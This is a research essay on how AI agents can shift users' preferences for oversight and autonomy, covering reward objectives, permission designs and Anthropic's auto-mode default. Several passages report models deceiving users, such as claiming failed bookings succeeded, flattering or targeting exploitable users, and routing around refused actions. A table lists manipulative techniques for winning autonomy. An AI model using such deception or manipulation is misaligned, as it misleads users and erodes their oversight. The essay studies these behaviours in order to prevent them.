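Final reward scores the whole sequence by the preference Maya has at the end. It assumes that people judge better with hindsight, and there is some evidence for this. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their first ratings of a language model's answers after acting on the answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. But later judgments also reflect whatever the agent has done to the person. Acting wins in a single step, by 5 to 2, because the action makes Maya accustomed, she approves of it once accustomed, and final reward ignores her original objection.

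Under initial reward, later changes in Maya's preferences don't count, so the agent seems to have no reason to cause them. This protects Maya if she starts out cautious, because her starting preference is for the agent to always ask. But if she started out used to the agent acting without asking, it would always do so. If a news story made her cautious again, the agent would keep acting unasked until she got used to it, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Measuring her preferences again every few months might not help, because she would probably report the preference the agent had kept in place.

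An assistant that optimizes initial reward can also change the preference it is trying to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he then dislikes.

### Objectives designed to limit influence

Myopic reward counts only the current step, so the agent gains no reward from making Maya more agreeable later. It asks her when she is cautious and acts without asking when she is accustomed. The drawbacks are that the agent can't plan ahead and that it can still be rewarded for influence that works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead would take that loss into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this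 was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Developers can also wrongly believe that a system is myopic. A recommender may choose one video at a time but select each to maximise the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its own results leads to the same policy as planning far ahead. An agent that chose each action by its predicted effect on whether Maya renews her subscription could have the same problem.

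The natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences she would have had at that step under the baseline. If she starts accustomed, the baseline would make her cautious from the second step, so the agent acts once and then asks. This avoids freezing her preferences, but the agent can't help her develop better ones than she would have had anyway. The objective can also allow harmful influence. Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the assistant still pushes him to be a poet.

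Constrained real-time reward allows only policies under which a person's preferences develop exactly as they would under the baseline, so it rules out even useful influence on them. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

With privileged reward, the developer chooses one preference as correct and uses it throughout. The informed preference that philosophers have tried to define is an obvious candidate. This objective is only as good as the developer's choice, and pursuing the chosen preference can still move the person away from it, as happened with Derek's ambition.

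Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, ParetoUD, themselves. It requires every version of the person to find the policy at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that version $\theta$ expects from $\pi$. Among the policies that pass, the agent selects one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. In one of their examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The three possible Taylors disagree about which is better but all think that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career.

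With always asking as the baseline, each action taken without asking leaves Maya's cautious version six points worse off, so always asking is the only policy that both versions accept. If always acting were the baseline, each request would leave her accustomed version five points worse off, and always acting would be the only acceptable policy. The result depends entirely on which policy counts as inaction. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August 2026. If it had treated whichever default was current as inaction, it could have used ParetoUD to defend manual approval in July and auto mode in September.

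### What the example leaves out

The four ratings don't show why Maya came to accept unasked actions. Suppose an unasked action saves her effort worth 6 points and a failure loses her 100. If she expects 10% of these actions to fail, she rates one at 6 − 10 = −4, which is cautious Maya's rating. If she expects 1% to fail, she rates one at 6 − 1 = 5, which is accustomed Maya's rating.

If she has learned that the true rate is 1%, each unasked action was worth 5 to her all along, and four of them are worth 20. If instead the true rate is 10%, and she has become so used to the agent that she no longer thinks about failures when she rates it, four unasked actions are worth −16 to her. Real-time reward gives a score of 11 in both cases, so the same policy is optimal under it whether she learned or became habituated.

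Carroll and colleagues make this point with two stories that have identical numbers. In one, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he opposes beforehand and welcomes afterwards. In the other, an AI personal trainer nudges Diana off the couch when she is tired, and she is glad once she has more energy. Many people would object to the first and might welcome the second, but no formula that uses only the numbers can distinguish them. This is partly because $\theta$ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in beliefs should generally not count as a change in the reward function, but existing methods for learning rewards from people's feedback don't separate the two.

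The example also omits the agent's most useful option, giving Maya information. Suppose the agent asks as usual in the first step and shows her its record, and she then lets it act without asking in the other three. Real-time reward gives this 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17, more than always acting or always asking. But a falsified record would get the same score if she believed it.

Maya also can't rate the change in her preferences. She might enjoy an agent that acts unasked but resent how it got her used to this. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such a preference only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions depend on the move from one state of mind to another.

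Finally, being asked keeps Maya cautious in the example, but real people may pay less attention to requests as they get more of them. If a hundred requests in a row got Maya used to being asked, always asking would change her too, and the baseline would lead to a Maya who no longer wants to be asked.

### Whether training on feedback rewards influence

Carroll and colleagues relate these objectives to existing methods. Training a recommender on clicks resembles maximising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, resembles maximising final reward, because people compare responses after reading them. These matches are idealised, describing what a perfect maximiser would do rather than what training produces in practice.

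In an early test, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one task, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but still learned to talk users out of booking. If Maya's agent hid its failures like this, its record would look clean, and she might give it more autonomy because of a false belief.

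Williams and colleagues also simulated conversations like those with a therapist. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and to behave well with everyone else. The researchers wrote these users to be exploitable, so the result shows that a model can learn to find such people, but not how common they are. They also let the model plan up to ten steps ahead, and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment is a poor test of the theory that planning further ahead encourages a model to influence users.

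In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't tell which users want what. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying only the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a dispute. The community had judged half of these people to be at fault.

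Before training, the model sided with about 34% of the at-fault posters without naming any fault of theirs. Training raised this rate by three to four points for every ten percentage points of training users who sought validation, and left it unchanged when none did. The model still distinguished at-fault posters from blameless ones as well as before, but it sided with both more often. Asking for honesty barely helped, as the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who didn't.

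When users' goals were visible during training, the model did learn to treat people differently. It sided at least 96% of the time with posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became less likely to side with other posters who were at fault. This fits the findings of Williams and colleagues, whose model had access to signs of who was exploitable. An agent that remembers months of Maya's reactions may be able to tailor its behaviour to her in the same way.

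A toy calculation shows how one group's feedback can affect everyone. Training often rewards a model while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of training to explain why models come to endorse users' false beliefs. If all unasked actions earn one reward and all requests another, the ideal result of such training is to multiply the odds of acting unasked by

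$$e^{d/\beta}$$

where $d$ is the average advantage of acting and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 60% of users give unasked actions 0.3 more reward than requests, and the other 40%, including Maya, give them 0.2 less. On average, acting earns 0.1 more. With $\beta = 0.05$, a model that acted unasked 20% of the time would do so about 65% of the time after training. If it can't tell the users apart, it will treat Maya the same way as the majority.

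Both experiments measured the model's behaviour towards simulated users, so they don't show whether real people's preferences would change. Neither tested whether an agent learns to make its users want less oversight. But they give developers reason to test for such effects directly, because standard sycophancy tests detected little or no change in either study. Zhang and colleagues also compared released models trained for empathy with the models they were built from. Five of the six usable empathy-trained models were more willing than the originals to side with at-fault posters who asked for honesty, although the models differed in other ways too.

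Some evidence comes from deployed systems. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that had made its models too flattering. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to many potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. They also tested a preference model, which supplies the reward in training by predicting which response people would prefer. It sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Sharma and colleagues caution that people may really want to defer to an AI, in which case the ratings aren't a mistake.

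Current training may be less short-sighted than its critics suggest. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) states that existing reinforcement learning for language models accounts only for immediate preferences, and *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar but milder criticism. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often add training data generated from written principles. These principles can include concern for a user's long-term interests, as Anthropic's do, and could counteract the incentive to please users in the moment, but human feedback still plays a central role in training.

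### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. They propose to set limits on that influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model separates things that Carroll and colleagues combine:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

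Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences, $b$ her beliefs and $a$ the AI's action. The last variable, $m$, is the design of the interaction, such as how the system words its requests or which setting is the default. Preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. Late at night, for example, Maya might want the prompts to stop but still value keeping her promises.

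The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, which it can only estimate. It must also respect five constraints:

1. Inner coherence limits how much it sets her layers of preference against each other.
2. Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole sequence when she looks back on it.
3. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast it may move her preferences away from a baseline.
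4. Epistemic integrity forbids it to make her factual beliefs less accurate.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty means keeping her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Separating beliefs from preferences is an improvement. If Maya relaxes her rules because she now knows the true failure rate, $b$ has changed and $\theta$ may not have. If she relaxes them because the agent hid its failures, the agent has violated epistemic integrity. Habituation is harder to detect, because Maya could approve every request unread while still correctly believing that 2% of actions fail. Her beliefs would be as accurate as before, so the agent would satisfy the epistemic integrity constraint. Her attention could be included in $x$, which covers the person's circumstances, but none of the five constraints directly protects it.

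Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as final reward. If the agent always acts, Maya ends up accustomed and approves of that policy, and if it always asks, she ends up cautious and approves of that one too. Both policies satisfy the constraint, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Bounded influence could prevent the agent from changing Maya too quickly, but only if someone decides how much change is too much. The formula also compares only average preferences, so it can miss some influence. Suppose Maya is halfway between cautious and accustomed, and would stay there under the baseline. An agent that was equally likely to push her to either extreme would not change the average, so it would count as having no influence. A measure that compared the full range of likely outcomes would avoid this.

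Epistemic integrity also has a technical problem, because it requires that the expected error in each relevant belief never rises. If Maya's estimate of the failure rate is already exactly right, seeing how the next email turns out can only move it away from the truth, so the constraint, strictly applied, would stop the agent from showing her the outcome.

ParetoUD rejects inaction if another policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the rest. Kanwal and Tran's criticism that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is therefore not quite right. They also say that inaction leaves preferences unchanged, but in the model of Carroll and colleagues, preferences can change under inaction. But both groups agree that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

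Constructive Alignment still needs a baseline, because bounded influence requires one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. By analogy, Maya's agent could be compared with a good human assistant, who would gradually take over routine replies and probably ask before moving a deadline. That seems more sensible than comparing it with an agent that asks forever, but people will disagree about what a good assistant would do.

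The paper reports no experiments. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret and influence, and where to set the limits. A developer could therefore nominally satisfy the constraints by setting loose limits. For now, the proposal is more useful as a list of effects to check for than as a training objective for an agent.

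## Tracking a preference without manipulating it

There is no formula for how much an agent may change what Maya wants, but her agent's developer still has to decide when the agent asks for permission, how it words the request and what happens if she ignores it. These choices affect what the agent learns about her preference and can also change that preference.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

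Suppose the agent has drafted 200 routine replies and Maya has corrected four of them. If it reports both numbers and lets her open the four, it is informing her. If it also recommends that she let it send such replies without asking her first, because this would save her several minutes a day, it is persuading her. If it mentions only the 196 good drafts, or makes the recommendation at 11pm because she agrees to more when she is tired, it is manipulating her. Unlike an honest record or a good reason, a manipulative message works only if Maya doesn't think carefully about it.

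An agent can manipulate users without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues rewarded a model only for good ratings, and it learned to talk simulated users out of booking. Similarly, a cautious developer might make an agent ask about everything, and so wear users down until they switch the questions off.

A user can have the final say and still be manipulated. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that people who make the final decision about whether to use something an AI made don't necessarily control the action it carries out. It also cites the philosopher Michael Klenk's view that designers need to specify where influence becomes manipulation.

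One practical test is to describe honestly how a technique works and ask whether the user would still accept it. The table applies this test to five ways an agent can influence how much autonomy it gets. The descriptions in the table are invented.

| Technique | Users would probably accept | Users would probably reject |
|---|---|---|
| How often it asks | "We ask about actions that are hard to undo." | "We ask about everything so that you will turn the questions off." |
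| How it words a request | "We name the recipient and what will change." | "We describe the command vaguely because people refuse fewer vague requests." |
| Which failures it reports | "We list every failure we know of." | "We leave out the failures you didn't notice." |
| When it suggests more autonomy | "We suggest it once you have read 200 good drafts." | "We suggest it after a long day, when people agree to more." |
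| Which default it starts with | "Most people chose this setting when we asked them." | "Few people change the default, and this one makes us more money." |

The test has limits. Maya might accept a technique only because it has already changed her, so the developer should ask users who haven't yet experienced it. She might also object to something harmless, such as an accurate warning that annoys her. The test is therefore better for flagging techniques for review than for defining manipulation.

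The common "Always allow" button both stops interruptions and gives the agent a lasting permission, so someone who only wants the interruptions to stop has to grant the permission too. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a study of permissions by Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used such buttons simply to make prompts go away. Presumably few of them would accept a button labelled "stop interrupting me, and let the agent do this for ever". A separate "ask me later" button would let them stop the interruptions without granting a lasting permission.

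Wording is harder to judge by intuition, because two honest descriptions of the same action can lead to different decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses a design that can detect this, assigning 80 volunteers to four interfaces, two of which contain identical facts. One of these lists the facts in order of time, and the other organises them around the combined effect of the agent's actions. If approval rates differ between these two interfaces, the difference must come from the presentation.

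Reports of failures can also mislead without containing anything false. A log of everything the agent did may include the moved deadline on line 340, where Maya could easily miss it. Mittal and colleagues argue that interfaces should instead compare what the agent did with how the user expected it to do the task, and show evidence such as screenshots or short replays. Maya would then see "you asked for a reply, and the agent also changed a date".

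### Auto mode as the default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as an option and called the existing practice of asking about every file edit and command "a safe default". On 14 August, auto mode replaced that default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set something else. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change.

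Anthropic mainly argues that manual approval was already failing. In its experiment with planted commands, the automated check stopped far more of them than human reviewers did. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Its performance also stayed the same regardless of session length. Apollo Research, an AI safety research company, then attacked the check with invented cases. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

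A third result is weaker support than it looks. The company Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent read. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed, the models themselves still resisted all but 0.09% of attacks, or about two in 2,160 if all three faced the full set, so the difference could easily be chance. The test also had no comparison group of people approving actions by hand.

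Users can easily leave auto mode by pressing Shift+Tab in the terminal or using a menu in the desktop app, and anyone who has pinned a different default keeps it. Administrators can set a default for everyone or turn auto mode off. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

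The new default means more checking for users who had effectively stopped supervising the agent. Auto mode sets aside the very broad rules that many people had written to let shell commands run freely, and sends those commands through the automated check.

The change also does fairly well on the disclosure test. Anthropic explained it publicly a week in advance, gave its evidence and shows a notice in the product. It also said openly that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours, which is presumably good for its business too. Many users would accept the new default on those terms. The change is weakest in how it treats people who had considered manual approval and decided to keep it. Because they had never changed a setting, Anthropic moved them to the new default along with everyone who had never thought about it.

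A more serious objection is that changing the default distorts later evidence of what users prefer. Suppose that, if asked, 400 of 1,000 users would choose auto mode and 600 would choose manual approval, and that one in five of those who dislike the default changes it. With manual approval as the default, 80 people use auto mode. With auto mode as the default, 880 people use it: the 400 who want it and 480 who don't but never switch. Usage rises from 8% to 88% without anyone's preference changing. If the developer reads the 88% as demand for autonomy, it may use that figure to justify an even more permissive default.

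Willison (2026) reports that when he asked how Anthropic ran Claude Code safely, he heard that "almost every single person uses auto mode" there. This suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept the risks it asks its customers to take. But auto mode is also the default inside the company, so its wide use is poor evidence that staff prefer it.

Asking each new user to choose would largely avoid this problem. If half of them see auto mode listed first and half see manual approval first, the developer can also measure how much the order affects their choice. Existing users who never chose could get the same question once. Answering would take perhaps 30 seconds, and the developer would have a record of what people picked when they had to choose.

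The October extension matters more for Maya's email than the August change. Anthropic's published safety figures are for Claude Code, where the dangerous actions are ones such as deleting files or leaking secrets. The automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A polite email that moves a deadline is irreversible once a client has read it, but so is every other email, so these criteria don't distinguish the one Maya wanted to approve.

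### Permissions with a narrower scope

A narrower permission can fit a person's wishes better. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval as the agent worked, and 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent could open. But "always allow" clicks kept widening these boundaries, and none of the products had a principled way to shrink them.

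Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash to make permissions more specific. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a standard that connects agents to tools such as email and file storage. When an agent wants to email a brochure, for example, ConLeash offers permissions that specify which files the agent may attach and who may receive them, not just whether it may use the email tool once or always. Later actions go ahead if they fall within limits the user has accepted, and ConLeash asks the user again about any that don't. Users can also write absolute rules in ordinary language, which the system turns into code and enforces regardless of the model's output.

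In the trial, 16 people each handled three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "allow once" and "always allow" buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without a prompt because an earlier permission covered them. With ConLeash, participants felt more confident that the agent would stay within what they had intended (a median of 5 out of 5, against 3 with the buttons). Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

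So people seem more willing to grant a lasting permission when it is narrow. This fits the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where 81.3% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant access with clear bounds. But the trial's results cover how often people granted permissions and how they felt about them, not how often they refused the harmful actions planted in the tasks. The participants were also paid 25 dollars to replay recorded tasks, with none of their own files at risk.

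Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had previously authorised, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash flagged 278 of these, while a version of auto mode from before the August changes stopped six. The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary, and auto mode is designed to catch dangerous actions rather than unauthorised ones. Still, the result suggests that an automated safety check is a poor substitute for asking what a particular user has agreed to.

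ConLeash's precision comes with interruptions and delays. It flagged 278 of 1,435 actions, or about one in five, and each flag would have meant a question for the developer. It also takes 4.69 seconds to classify an action with a language model, which adds nearly eight minutes to a task with 100 actions unless it can reuse earlier results. ConLeash couldn't turn the preference "don't touch my photos" into a rule, and it has no way to express "allow for today".

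Users should also be able to say whether a refusal applies to one command or to anything that achieves the same result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with what they had refused.

### Showing the decisions an agent made unasked

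Maya can't set limits on choices she doesn't know the agent is making. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar. While the main agent works, Sidecar reads its progress and lists decisions that the user's instructions left open, along with ideas worth exploring. It can't change the work itself. Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without, either building a small web tool or making short videos.

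With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it. They also felt more involved in what the AI was doing. Six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, in time to step in. But the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some of the information was also at the wrong level. One designer saw details of an algorithm, which they had deliberately left to the agent, and would rather have known where it got the font. Five participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, so they might pay less attention to Sidecar after a month.

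*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, looks at what happens after the agent has finished. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of an aquarium trip. The agent finds the correct price for state residents, but some of the pupils aren't residents, and the teacher learns only on arrival that they must pay a surcharge. A path map would show the other prices and the assumption behind each.

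The researchers tested the idea on 48 people with some knowledge of statistics. Each answered one question after seeing a single analysis and another after seeing three or nine, all defensible. The single analysis was always the most extreme one available. The researchers measured reliance by dividing how far a person's estimate moved by the distance from their initial estimate to the extreme result, so 0 means ignoring the result and 1 means adopting it. Seeing several analyses lowered this measure by 0.28 (uncertainty interval 0.15 to 0.41). When shown only one analysis, people rarely thought of alternatives, and only six named a specific one when asked what they would try next.

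Participants spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses and found it more demanding. Nine analyses brought only a little more benefit than three. An extra 138 seconds on each of 20 emails a day would take Maya 46 minutes, so her agent should show alternatives only for the few decisions that matter. It should also show them before it sends anything, because they are little use once the client has read the reply.

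Neither experiment measured whether people gave an agent more or less autonomy afterwards. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), a study of researchers who use agents for long projects, every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were useful, and less when they couldn't. That is a reasonable response to better information, but it also gives a developer who wants users to delegate more a reason to show mainly the decisions that turned out well.

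### A procedure for keeping up with a preference

The steps below combine these findings with the arguments about learning, habituation and consent. No study has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Give deliberate choices more weight than quick approvals | Proposal |
| 2. Limit each permission to certain actions, people or files | Tested with 16 people by Li and colleagues, for uptake and opinion |
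| 3. Make each permission expire | Proposal |
| 4. Ask again after a failure, a new model or a new kind of task | Proposal |
| 5. Show failures as well as successes | Proposal, though researchers have tested displays of an agent's decisions with 16 and 48 people |
| 6. Cut autonomy on weak evidence, but extend it only with explicit consent | Proposal |
| 7. Don't reward the agent for the autonomy it gains | Proposal |

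The reason for the first step is that approvals say surprisingly little about delegation, even when the user reads everything. If Maya approves a draft, she is telling the agent that the draft is fine, not that she would have been happy for it to go out unread. Suppose she is equally likely to want routine replies sent unasked or to want to see them. A new piece of evidence changes the odds like this:

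$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{she wants them sent unasked})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{she wants to see them})}$$

If 2% of drafts are bad, an attentive Maya approves 98% of them whether or not she wants drafts sent without her review. The ratio is 1, so even 200 approvals don't change the odds. Suppose the agent instead asks her directly on a quiet morning, when she would say yes 90% of the time if she wanted this and 20% of the time if she didn't. A yes raises the probability that she wants it from 50% to 82%. If she is rushing, and would say yes 95% of the time if she wanted it and 80% if she didn't, a yes raises the probability only to 54%.

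Deliberate choices can also fail. In Yan's study, people who wrote rules blocked less overreach than people who reviewed each action. The gap was still 25 percentage points among participants recruited before random assignment ended, although only 16 of them wrote rules. A rule that decides in advance what the agent may do, such as "never delete client email", is safer than one that tells the agent to ask, because it doesn't depend on how well the user reads the prompt.

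*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a prototype coding agent of the same name that adjusts to its user. It scores each action it proposes using 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. It asks about actions that score below 0.20, carries out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them for review, and carries out the rest silently. The developer can inspect the learned preferences and revoke one without losing the others, which most agents don't allow. In a test with a simulated cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that an AI judge classified as needing approval. Claude Code, given written instructions from the same simulated developer, asked about two. The test was a single run with no real developers.

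In that test, Hedwig also treated approval of at least 90% of actions as a sign that a developer would like fewer questions. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts on average, so a typical user would meet that threshold whether or not they had read the prompts. It would be safer for Hedwig to offer to ask fewer questions than to assume the developer wants that. Pu and colleagues recommend making this kind of offer in Sidecar, because someone who ignores its panel while busy during one wait hasn't asked to see less.

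An agent should ask separately about new kinds of task, because people can't authorise what they haven't imagined. Pochampally and colleagues note that users of a general-purpose agent never fully know what it might do, which makes permission in advance both more important and harder to give. When Maya connects the agent to her calendar, it should not assume that her rules for email apply there too.

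The asymmetry in the sixth step follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose an unnecessary question costs Maya 20 cents' worth of attention, and an action she would not have authorised costs her five dollars. The agent should go back to asking as soon as the chance that she would object is above 0.20/5, or 4%. One complaint could be enough to raise it that far. The agent should not use the same calculation to extend its own autonomy when the chance falls below 4%, because it would be estimating that chance from behaviour it has helped to shape, and even if the estimate were correct, she would not have given permission. When the agent cuts its autonomy, it should tell her and let her reverse the change, since she may have meant what she originally said.

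The last step applies to people as well as models. Training can reward an agent for making its user easier to please, and a product team has much the same incentive if its target is the share of actions that run without asking the user. Every technique in the earlier table would help the team hit that target. The team would do better to measure how often users later wish they had stopped an action, how often the agent asks needlessly, and how accurately users estimate its failure rate. Then the team's results wouldn't depend on how much Maya chose to delegate.

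### When asking changes the answer

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues caution that people may not know what they want and that asking them explicitly can change it, so even a careful question can create the preference it is meant to discover. Recommendations are especially influential. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* reported following the agent's top suggestion 80% of the time when it laid out the options with reasons. The suggestions may simply have been good, but an agent has a conflict of interest when it recommends more autonomy for itself.

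The agent can reduce this effect by leaving out the recommendation when it asks about its own permissions, varying the order of the options and keeping the current arrangement if the user doesn't answer. The developer can also measure the effect by asking a random half of users about routine replies after one month, then asking everyone after three. If the first group then wants the agent to have more autonomy than the second group does, but knows no more about how often the agent fails, the earlier question probably steered them. The developer should then change the question and stop treating those answers as settled.

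This doesn't remove all influence. But an agent that never asks also influences its user through whatever default it leaves in place, and she is less likely to notice that influence.

The second objection is that each question uses attention that Maya needs for reviewing risky actions. Of the 21 experienced engineers Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. A question about a permission should save Maya more time than it takes. If she needs two minutes to read the record and decide, and each review takes 30 seconds, the permission has to cover more than four actions before it expires. It isn't worth asking her about an invoice that the agent sends once a quarter.

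Renewing ten permissions every month, at two minutes each, would also take four hours a year. Maya could go through them together in one sitting, but she would be likely to approve a long list as carelessly as a long series of prompts. The agent should let permissions she hardly uses lapse without asking her. After a failure, another might happen before the agent finds a good moment to ask Maya a question, so it should stop acting unasked immediately and save the question for later.

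### The procedure applied to Maya

On her first day, Maya spends five minutes on her settings. She lets the agent edit files and run tests in one project folder until the end of the month, blocks payments and deletions, and asks to see every email.

After ten working days she has approved 200 routine drafts. The agent doesn't count the 140 she approved in under two seconds. She read the other 60 properly and found nothing wrong. She initially expected 2% to fail, and 60 clean drafts lower that estimate to one in 110, or about 0.9%. That is still above the 0.4% at which she should stop reviewing, so the agent doesn't suggest that she stop. It offers to collect the drafts so that she can read them all at once after lunch.

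Seven working days later, she has read 140 more drafts without finding a fault, and the estimate reaches 0.4%. The next Monday, the agent shows her that she has read 200 drafts without correcting any and approved another 140 too quickly for anyone to know whether she read them. She can open any of these drafts. The agent then gives her two options in random order. She can keep seeing every draft, or let the agent send routine replies to her regular clients for a month, except those that mention a date, a price or a new promise. She chooses the second. If she had closed the window without choosing, she would have kept seeing every draft.

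A week later, a client asks for an earlier deadline. The agent drafts a reply agreeing to it but, because the draft contains a date, holds it with a note: "This would bring the deadline forward by a week." Maya has time to do the work but wants to ask for something in return, so she rewrites the email. In the original story, she didn't get to make this decision.

The exception might also fail, because current rule systems can't enforce every rule. ConLeash, for example, couldn't enforce one against inviting outsiders to calendar events. If the agent missed the date and sent the email, Maya's complaint would be enough for it to go back to asking about all emails to clients. It wouldn't change her rules for code. It would tell her what it had changed and ask the next morning how far the restriction should go.

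In the third month, the developer replaces the model behind the agent. The permission for routine replies ends. The agent tells Maya why and shows her what is known about the new model. She decides to read drafts for a week before renewing the permission.

Over the three months, she spends about 15 minutes on settings, questions and renewals, and 70 minutes reading the 140 drafts that she might otherwise have approved unread. If the permission covers 15 emails a day for about 40 working days, it saves her five hours of review, or more than three and a half hours after subtracting the time she spent. She also has a record of what she agreed to and when.

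She might instead have looked at the same record and decided to keep reading every draft, because she likes to know what goes out in her name. The agent would then continue showing them to her and wouldn't repeat the suggestion unless she raised it or something relevant changed. The procedure would have worked just as well, although the agent would have gained no autonomy.
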